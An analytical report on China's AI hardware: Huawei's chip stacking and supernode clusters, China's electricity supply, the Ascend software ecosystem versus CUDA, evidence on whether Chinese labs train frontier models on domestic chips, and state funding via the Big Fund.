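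### Can China get the bonding machines?

China can still buy many of the machines it needs. Epoch AI found no export controls on machines that bond whole wafers, for which Austria's EV Group is the key supplier. It also lists machines that bond individual dies as uncontrolled, but TechSoda describes them as strictly controlled. Sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in die-bonding machines, fit Epoch AI's account better. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, though Besi sells other equipment too.

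Export controls cover machines that fill the vertical connections with metal and some of the machines that etch them. These controls matter more as layers are added. Chinese toolmakers are working on alternatives, and Naura presented a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

### Folded accelerators in 2030

Huawei will use several more phone generations to improve the process before it folds an Ascend chip. Phones are a sensible place to start because their dies are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 990 its first folded accelerator, around 2030. Three or more layers would come later, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*.

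Nvidia will probably adopt stacking first. Its Feynman accelerators, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for an unfolded Ascend on N+4. Nvidia's density advantage would then be nearly fourfold, up from about twofold today. Two full layers of N+4 in 2030 would have about 275 million, which would reduce the advantage to about twofold again if Nvidia made no further progress.

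## Can larger clusters and abundant electricity make up for weaker chips?

Larger clusters partly make up for weaker chips, especially when a system serves one model to many users. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and has about 1.7 times the 16-bit throughput of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the same period. It also uses about 2.3 times as much energy per calculation. China can easily supply the extra electricity, but cheap power does little to relieve its shortage of chips.

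### Why AI work needs many chips

Storing DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights at one byte each takes six 910Cs. Training needs even more memory, and a single chip would take centuries to finish a large training run.

There are several ways to divide the work, and they produce very different amounts of traffic between chips. Huawei engineers measured this for a model with two trillion weights, as Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, report:

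| Method | How it divides the work | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Cuts each layer's matrices into pieces | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | Gives each chip part of a long text | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | Puts specialised parts of the model on different chips | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | Gives different examples to each copy of the model | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | Puts successive layers on different chips | 0.1% |

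With tensor parallelism, the chips have to combine their results in every layer before any of them can continue, so a slow link delays them all. Manufacturers therefore connect limited groups of chips with a fast "scale-up" network and use a slower "scale-out" network between these groups. In Nvidia's current racks, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack but only 100 to GPUs outside it, according to Epoch AI. A larger scale-up network lets more of the communication run at the higher speed.

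Huawei's rotating chairman Wang Tao said in September 2026 that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in 100,000-chip clusters built from ordinary servers. *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026) reports that in a Huawei simulation, building the cluster from supernodes of about 4,000 chips instead let it use 2.75 times as much of its peak throughput. If communication took exactly 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). A 2.75-fold gain requires communication to take at least 64% of the time, or savings elsewhere.

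### CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's own description of the system, describes twelve racks that hold 48 servers with eight 910Cs each, and four more racks that hold switches. The network is non-blocking, which means that all the chips can send data at full speed at once. Sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds under a microsecond of delay. Each chip can send about 400 gigabytes a second, less than half as much as a GPU in Nvidia's rack.

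Copper cables can carry data this fast only over short distances, so a system of 16 racks needs optical links. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator, and no copper links. Epoch AI, however, describes copper links inside each rack. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 GPUs in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

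The table uses estimates from SemiAnalysis, the firm of Patel and colleagues, as reproduced in the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit throughput | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
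| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per PFLOPS | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

The power figures are less certain than the throughput figures, and the current version of Patel and colleagues' article gives ratios of 4.1 for total power and 2.5 for power per calculation. Nvidia also claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation in the table.

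Huawei's results for serving models look better than the energy comparison suggests. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers have 256 specialised "experts", but only eight of them process each token. Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 320 dies, one per die. During decoding, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens a second, with every user receiving a token at least every 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 tokens a second per Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

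The two figures were measured differently. Huawei ran a benchmark with texts of a fixed length, while DeepSeek reported an average from its own deployment. Still, the result is good evidence that a large, fast network can bring a weaker chip close to the H800 on a suitable task. This approach works less well for users who want very fast answers. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time limit to 15 milliseconds per token, output fell by 72%, to 538 tokens a second per chip.

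### Why the Atlas 950's bandwidth is hard to compare

Huawei designed CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950, for up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. In September 2025 Xu put its total bandwidth at 16.3 petabytes a second, 62 times that of the Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for late 2026. But the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many accelerators, so its bandwidth per accelerator is lower, at 2 terabytes a second (counting both directions) compared with 3.6 for each Rubin GPU.

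The two companies' figures also measure different things. Nvidia's network is non-blocking, so its GPUs can all use their full bandwidth at once, whichever chips in the rack they are sending data to. Huawei's figure is how much data each chip can send into the network. How much of that data arrives on time depends on the distance it travels and the other traffic on its route.

Epoch AI expects the Atlas 950 to follow the UB-Mesh design, in which a rack holds eight boards with eight chips each. Every chip links directly to the seven others on its board and to one chip on each of the other seven boards. It reaches the remaining 49 chips in the rack through a neighbour. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and switches connect eight pods. Liao and colleagues estimate that the design needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network. In their simulations,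 training was at most 7% slower than on a non-blocking network.

The design gives each chip 72 data lanes, of which 16 lead out of the rack. If the Atlas 950 divides its bandwidth the same way, each chip could send about 1 terabyte a second in total, but only about 220 gigabytes of that beyond its rack. That would be about twice what one of Nvidia's current GPUs can send beyond its rack, and about an eighth of what a Rubin GPU can send within its rack. Huawei does not publish what would be the most useful figure, the bisection bandwidth, which is the amount of data that two halves of the system can exchange at once.

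The largest version may also be rare. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the system Huawei prepared for an October conference in Jinan had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives 1,024 chips as the maximum for this generation.

### What Huawei announced in September 2026

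Huawei has also scaled down its next system, the Atlas 960. In 2025 Xu planned for it to have 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops at FP8 (an exaflop is 1,000 PFLOPS). The version Huawei announced on 17 September 2026 has 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops. A full Atlas 950 has the same FP8 throughput but uses twice as many chips.

Its main novelty is near-packaged optics. Ordinary optical modules plug into the edge of a server, so the signal must first cross the circuit board as electricity. Huawei's new optical engine converts it to light within a few centimetres of the accelerator, which saves power and reduces delay. According to Huawei, 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per accelerator. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits better because that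 many modules at 800 gigabits a second carry about as much as 5,500 engines at 7.2 terabits.

Huawei also said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with 910C chips, up from 300 a year earlier. If all of them are full-sized, they contain at least 384,000 accelerators and draw about 560 megawatts. DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* reports that several Atlas 960s can form a cluster of 512,000 chips, or up to a million with a different layout. These figures are limits of the network design, and Huawei has not announced a customer for a cluster of that size.

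Other Chinese companies have chosen smaller systems. Alibaba presented a cabinet with 128 accelerators in September 2025. In November 2025 Baidu announced supernodes with 256 and 512 of its Kunlun chips for 2026, and the server maker Sugon showed one with 640 accelerators. None of these companies has published results as detailed as Huawei's for CloudMatrix.

### Which workloads gain

Large mixture-of-experts models with many users gain the most from larger clusters. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more total memory and memory bandwidth, and the messages between experts are small. Long conversations also benefit, because the system can keep their intermediate results in shared memory instead of recalculating them.

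A model that fits on a single eight-chip server gains little from a supernode, unless it has to share data with other programs. The hardest tasks are those that need constant data exchange among more chips than one rack holds, and weaker chips make this situation more likely. Matching the 16-bit throughput of one 72-GPU Nvidia rack takes about 230 of Huawei's 910C chips, so work that fits in one Nvidia rack has to be spread across seven or eight Huawei racks.

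Training falls in between. Tensor parallelism usually runs within groups of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, which suits Huawei's 64-chip racks. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, each chip kept at least 95% of its performance when the cluster grew to about 64,000 chips. They checked their simulator against prototype hardware, but no one has published such a result from a working cluster of that size.

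### More parts, more failures

One broken part can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips, because the chips depend on each other's results. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure every 26 minutes. At the same rate, CloudMatrix's 6,912 optical modules would have a failure about every six hours.

Liao and colleagues estimate that the network of an 8,192-chip system would fail every 14 hours with a conventional design and every 98 hours with theirs, which relies more on copper. If each repair took 75 minutes, the network would be available 91.6% of the time with the conventional design and 98.8% with theirs. Faster fault-finding could raise the availability of their design to 99.8%, the same figure Huawei now claims for the Atlas 960.

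The UB-Mesh design also includes a spare accelerator in each rack, which takes over when one of the other 64 breaks. This reduces interruptions while keeping only 1.5% of the chips out of normal use. Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-GPU racks, so building and maintaining pods of thousands of chips will probably be difficult for Huawei too.

### How much electricity China has

Patel and colleagues argue that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". The figures support the first half of that claim. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. At the end of October 2026 it had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The net increase was about 409 gigawatts, including roughly 186 of solar and 118 of wind.

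Solar panels and wind turbines in China typically average about 13% and 23% of their rated capacity, so one year's additions would supply around 50 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. If each draws 1.8 kW, the maximum per chip in Huawei's eight-chip 950DT server, they would need 2.7 gigawatts, excluding cooling.

China also appears to have spare generating capacity. Its power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Large producers' output rose by only 1.8% over the same period. These figures overstate the power available at any moment, because part of the fall in hours reflects the growing share of solar and wind, and data centres also need power on windless nights.

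Much of the renewable power is in the west, far from the big coastal cities. The government's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, therefore steers data centres to eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. Distance from those cities matters little for training within one site or for most chatbots, since light travels 2,000 km through fibre in about 10 milliseconds. But that delay is almost 5,000 times the 2.1 microseconds that Huawei promises inside an Atlas 950, so distant data centres cannot work together as one supernode.

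### What cheap power can offset

Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 price of electricity in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a CloudMatrix running all year would use about $270,000 of electricity, and an Nvidia system with the same throughput would use about $120,000. The difference of about $150,000 is less than 2% of the $8.2 million that a CloudMatrix reportedly cost.

Local governments further reduce the cost of powering Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with Nvidia chips did not qualify. The subsidies followed complaints from internet companies that Chinese chips needed more electricity than Nvidia's H20, reportedly 30% to 50% more for the same output.

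The table shows the cost of running one PFLOPS of 16-bit throughput for 1,000 hours. The American price is roughly the 2025 industrial average.

| System | Price per MWh | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, United States | $90 | $73 |
| CloudMatrix 384, cheap Chinese region | $56 | $104 |
| CloudMatrix 384, same region, bill halved | $28 | $52 |

A generous subsidy can therefore more than offset CloudMatrix's energy-cost disadvantage against Nvidia's 2025 rack. But it would not be enough against Rubin if Nvidia's efficiency claim holds for the same kind of work.

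### Why it cannot replace chips

Operators can use extra power to run each chip slightly faster. But a higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, so power grows roughly with the cube of the speed. Running 10% faster takes about 33% more power, and it barely speeds up decode, which is mostly limited by memory bandwidth. Cheap electricity also makes it worthwhile to keep old, inefficient accelerators running longer.

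Larger clusters and abundant electricity add little to China's total computing power, and larger supernodes need more of the parts that China lacks. One Atlas 960 with 4,096 chips would use about 33,000 stacks of scarce HBM3E memory, if each chip has eight.

Reuters nevertheless reported in July 2025 that many Chinese data centres ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Local governments had built many of them quickly, often far from customers and with a mixture of chips. Better scheduling could use some of this capacity for small jobs, but it can't turn scattered older servers into the large, tightly connected clusters that leading laboratories want.

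Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so matching that output would take around 46 million chips and 83 gigawatts of power. China adds enough wind and solar power in less than two years to supply them, but Huawei would need about 30 years to make the chips at its estimated 2026 rate.

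## Can Chinese labs train leading AI models on domestic chips?

Chinese labs can train large models on domestic chips, but there is little evidence that China's best models of late 2026 were initially trained on them. The best-documented cases are two Huawei models from 2025, which roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 in Huawei's own tests. Stronger Chinese models now run on domestic chips, but running a model is much easier than training one. Software is a large part of what makes training on these chips difficult.

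### From a model to a chip

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. Their code describes operations such as multiplying two matrices, and mostly doesn't depend on which chip will run it. Several layers of software then translate these operations into instructions the chip can run.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets researchers describe a model | PyTorch | PyTorch, or Huawei's MindSpore |
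| Compiler | Translates code for the chip and merges operations | NVCC, Triton | CANN's compilers, Triton-Ascend |
| Kernels | Carry out individual operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator library |
| Communication library | Combines results from many chips | NCCL | HCCL |

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, or a few merged ones, on the chip. The programmer decides how to cut the matrices into tiles that fit the chip's fast internal memory and when to fetch the next tile. These choices can make one kernel several times as fast as another on the same chip.

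Huawei connects PyTorch to its chips with an add-on called torch_npu, which matches each PyTorch operation to a CANN kernel. For serving models, vLLM-Ascend replaces large parts of the open-source program vLLM. Yu found that vLLM-Ascend supports only some of the CUDA version's features, and that the supported features vary between releases.

CUDA is hard to displace because programmers have been writing and correcting kernels for it since 2007. Research groups often publish new methods as CUDA code first, so users of other chips have to wait for someone to rewrite it. CUDA is also the standard for checking other code. DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a language that can target several kinds of chip. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its main model that year, says engineers designed the TileLang kernels to match handwritten CUDA versions bit for bit. Such checks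 matter because a faulty kernel may keep running but return slightly wrong numbers, which can spoil a training run much later.

China's chipmakers also have incompatible software platforms, which split the available programmers among them. Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory that uses the name Z.ai abroad, adapted its GLM-5 model to chips from seven companies, according to *GLM-5* (2026). Each company has its own compiler and kernels, so engineers have to repeat much of the work for each one.

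### China's answers to CUDA

Huawei released CANN in 2018 and kept most of it closed for years. In August 2025 it announced it would make CANN open source. Its rotating chairman, Xu, later promised to open the compiler's interfaces and publish most of the other code by the end of that year. Access to the code lets outside programmers fix faults without waiting for Huawei's engineers.

DeepSeek has become Huawei's most important outside partner. On 30 September 2026, it released programming tools it had developed with Huawei for Ascend chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the release, which included Ascend support for TileLang and for DeepSeek's own libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts in mixture-of-experts models.

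Programmers can also avoid CUDA by using Triton, a language from OpenAI. They write kernels in a form of Python and leave many of the details to a compiler. Huawei's version translates Triton code for Ascend chips, so a kernel can move between chips with few changes, though it may run slowly until someone adjusts the tile sizes.

Two other chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, have designed their software to resemble Nvidia's CUDA, so customers can often recompile their programs instead of rewriting them. Nvidia's licence terms forbid some ways of translating CUDA programs to run on other chips, but Moore Threads says its software complies with the terms.

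Hygon's software follows ROCm, AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on 224 Hygon accelerators with PyTorch. Compatibility saved the developers from starting from scratch, but they still had to adapt the software and patch individual operations, and communication between servers slowed training. A run on 224 chips is also weak evidence of how training would perform on 10,000.

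Huawei has also made its hardware easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips use a model called SIMD, in which one instruction processes a long row of numbers at once and programmers have to plan how data moves through the chip. Nvidia's chips use SIMT, in which programmers write code for a single thread and the chip runs thousands of threads, switching to others when some are waiting for memory. SIMT suits irregular work, such as picking out the few earlier tokens that matter in a long text.

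The Ascend 950 supports both models. According to Xu, it can also fetch data from memory in blocks of 128 bytes, down from 512. If a program needs 128 bytes from a scattered location, an older chip has to fetch four times as much data as necessary.

Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software has become. Shan and Patel call its ecosystem mature, while Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA. They may have different users in mind. Shan and Patel examined code from DeepSeek, which has very strong engineers and works directly with Huawei. The outside team in Yu's field study needed twelve patches to get two models running.

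### How to measure a training run

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated throughput that a job actually achieves. A simple version of the formula is:

utilisation = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × rated throughput)

Parameters are a model's weights, and the active ones are the weights it uses for a given token. The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. This version leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

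Meta reported 38% to 43% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. Training speed also depends on a chip's peak performance, which is lower for the Ascend 910C than for the H100. A 910C at 34% utilisation delivers about 270 TFLOPS, while an H100 at 40% delivers about 400.

It also matters which stage of training a claim refers to. In pretraining, a new model learns to predict text by processing trillions of tokens. Post-training adjusts an existing model with worked examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Inference, or serving, is running the finished model, which leaves its parameters unchanged.

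| Model | Parameters | Chips | Utilisation | Stage on Chinese chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends | 52% | All training | Huawei paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | All training | Huawei paper |
| Ling-Plus, March 2025 | 290 billion | Several unnamed types | Not given | Part of pretraining | Ant paper and press |
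| Spark X1.5, November 2025 | 293 billion | Ascends | Not given | All training | iFlytek statements |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | 16 billion | Ascends | Not given | All training | Zhipu and Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34% | Post-training by an outside team | Technical report and Shenzhen government |

### Huawei's own models

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, gives the clearest account of pretraining on Chinese chips. The team trained a dense model from scratch on 13.2 trillion tokens. Every parameter in a dense model is active for every token, so most of the computation is large, regular matrix multiplications. Utilisation was about 43% at first and rose to 52% after the team merged kernels and overlapped communication with computation.

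Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because some experts receive more tokens than others, which overloads some chips while others wait. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the team raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30% by improving communication, saving memory and moving experts between chips to balance the load. Training ran at 1.46 million tokens a second. At that speed, training on 13.2 trillion tokens would take about 105 days without interruptions.

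Huawei also designed the larger model to suit its chips. The team used a simulator to compare about 10,000 possible designs, and made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256 so they would divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that an Ascend chip multiplies. A laboratory that moves a model designed for Nvidia's chips to Ascend will probably get lower utilisation at first.

These papers are good evidence that Ascend clusters can complete a large pretraining run. However, Huawei reported the figures itself, and its engineers could get help from the chips' designers. In July 2025, an anonymous group alleged that a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, reused parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied this.

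### iFlytek, Ant and Zhipu

The speech-recognition company iFlytek has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so it had a strong reason to switch to domestic chips early. In October 2023 it and Huawei opened a computing platform with more than 10,000 Ascend chips. The company says it has used only Chinese chips to train its Spark X1 reasoning model and the later X1.5, which has 30 billion active parameters. In 2025 it said that work with Huawei had raised the Ascend 910B's efficiency in training reasoning models from 20% to nearly 80% of an Nvidia system's. These percentages are relative to an Nvidia system, so they aren't comparable with the utilisation figures in the table.

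Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, trained its Ling models on a mix of chips. Its 2025 paper *Every FLOP Counts* identifies five types of accelerator only by letter, but the specifications of two match Nvidia's A100 and H800. Ant estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan with high-performance chips and 5.08 million yuan with cheaper ones, a saving of 20%. Bloomberg reported that the cheaper hardware included Chinese chips, but neither its report nor the paper gives their share of the training.

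Zhipu's clearest claim of training on domestic chips is for GLM-Image, an image generator. Zhipu and Huawei said they trained it entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, but it is far smaller than Zhipu's main language models.

Some press accounts also said that Zhipu had trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, entirely on Huawei chips. The part of the *GLM-5* report about Chinese chips doesn't support this, because it describes how to run the finished model on them, not how to pretrain it. For example, it says that one Chinese server ran the model about as well as two foreign GPUs or clusters (the wording is unclear).

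Zhipu now uses Chinese chips on a large scale. In August 2026 it said that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with about 300 billion parameters, ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). A month earlier it finished building a "1GW-class" data centre that uses only Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). If each chip draws 1.8 kW, 100,000 chips need 180 megawatts, so the gigawatt figure may describe the site's eventual capacity.

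Zhipu is still spending money to move to domestic hardware. In September it raised about $5 billion, partly to adapt its software to Chinese chips and write kernels for them (杨, 2026, *智谱宣布完成约 50 亿美元融资，用于下一代 GLM 基础模型研发*). An unconfirmed commentary on the investor website 东方财富网 describes a team of 150 people building a training system for these chips (*揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*).

### DeepSeek, from R2 to V5

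DeepSeek's experience is the best-known evidence against training on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use them for R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. The newspaper attributed the failure to unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept working on Ascend for inference.

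DeepSeek published a preview of its next large release, V4, on 24 April 2026 and the final V4-Pro on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) presents the model as a symbolic break from Nvidia and notes that DeepSeek's report puts Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same validation framework.

But *DeepSeek-V4* makes the narrower claim that DeepSeek tested one method, which overlaps communication between experts with computation, on both kinds of chip. The method made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative did. The code DeepSeek released for it at the time was for CUDA.

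DeepSeek probably pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) does not name the training hardware, but the technical report describes kernels that use features specific to Nvidia's GPUs. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import.

Huawei's chips have since handled some further training of V4. The Shenzhen government said in June that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained V4-Pro, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). The following month, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described what appears to be the same project. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters to make it better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. Its average score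 on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

The report also explains what slowed the chips down. Utilisation was only 11.7% with publicly available settings. In the team's measurements, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. DeepSeek's attention method, which selects parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the remaining time. The arithmetic units were mostly idle during these steps because the chip was busy finding and moving data. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the matrix units more than 90% busy.

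The team raised utilisation to 34.2% by dividing the work differently, making better use of the servers' ordinary processors and rewriting kernels. An AI agent did some of the kernel work, using a mathematical solver to help choose tile sizes. Such agents could weaken CUDA's advantage, since much of it comes from years of skilled programming.

Post-training needs far less computing power than pretraining. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 294 billion operations. At 34% utilisation, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would process about 900,000 tokens a second. At that rate, pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this size, would take more than a year. Ten thousand chips could do it in about 38 days, but only if utilisation stayed the same and the cluster kept running.

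Industry sources told the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek planned to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that training would take place in 2027, mainly on the Ascend 950. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. A successful V5 would be much stronger evidence than the Pangu papers, because DeepSeek is a leading lab that previously tried Ascend and failed.

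### Why running models is going better

Huawei and Cambricon supported DeepSeek's V4 preview on the day it was released. According to TrendForce, only Nvidia had previously offered same-day support, while other chipmakers typically took months.

By December 2026, Ascend 950s were handling substantial customer traffic for the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek reused stored results from earlier requests for most of the input, so the chips had far fewer than 98,000 new tokens to process, but this is still a good result for a service with real customers. DeepSeek also published its serving software, DeepInfer, so other companies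 can use it.

Inference is less demanding than training because separate groups of chips can serve separate users, so if one group fails, the others continue. Inference also doesn't need the backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's parameters, or the kernels that the backward pass requires. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) found that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training.

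### What "mixed hardware" means

Labs rarely spread one training run across Nvidia and Chinese chips, because the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones. They usually use each type for a different job.

Many Chinese labs still have Nvidia chips from before the controls tightened. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Chinese companies also bought large numbers of H20s, which are poor for pretraining but good for inference and for reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time generating answers. The H200 is much better for pretraining, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China.

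Chinese labs can use newer hardware by renting chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

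The American licensing rule of November 2026 makes this harder. If those 300 servers held eight H100s each, they would have more than three times the computing power that triggers the rule.

Some labs also use smuggled chips, though how many is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

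Domestic chips can help with training even if they only run finished models, because every customer request that an Ascend chip handles frees time on Nvidia chips for training. A lab can therefore truthfully say its service runs on Chinese chips while still depending on Nvidia to develop its next model.

### What limits the laboratories, and how their models rank

Chinese lab leaders mostly complain about having too little computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading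 American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

The shortage continued through 2026. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on 6 December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint. His team had responded by redesigning the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its calculations. Yan said M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months. Such savings help on any chip, so labs with more chips still have an advantage.

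Rankings seldom separate models by the hardware used to train them. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That is a strong result for a model that runs on Chinese chips, but Zhipu's announcement covered using the chips to serve the model, not to pretrain it.

Pangu Ultra, one of the language models with a detailed paper about pretraining on Chinese chips, scored 80.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. R1 came out in January 2025, so by December 2026 this level of performance was almost two years behind the frontier. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) covers five models trained on Chinese chips and names LongCat-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Meituan released a successor,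 LongCat-2.5, in November 2026.

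## How does the Chinese state fund the industry and find it buyers?

The Chinese state funds chip companies mainly by buying shares in them. Its national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has lined up 687 billion yuan (about $100 billion) since 2014. Local funds, tax relief, cheap loans and stock-market listings provide more. Since 2023 officials have also steered government offices, data centres and chip factories towards Chinese products, often through unpublished instructions. In November 2026 Beijing was holding back several hundred thousand Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China import.

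### What the Big Fund buys

The Big Fund consists of three companies, one for each phase. Shareholders provide the capital, and managers use it to buy minority stakes in chip companies or in the subsidiaries that own their factories. The main manager is Sino IC Capital, whose largest owner is the investment arm of China Development Bank, a state policy bank. The fund is supposed to sell its stakes eventually and return the money to its shareholders.

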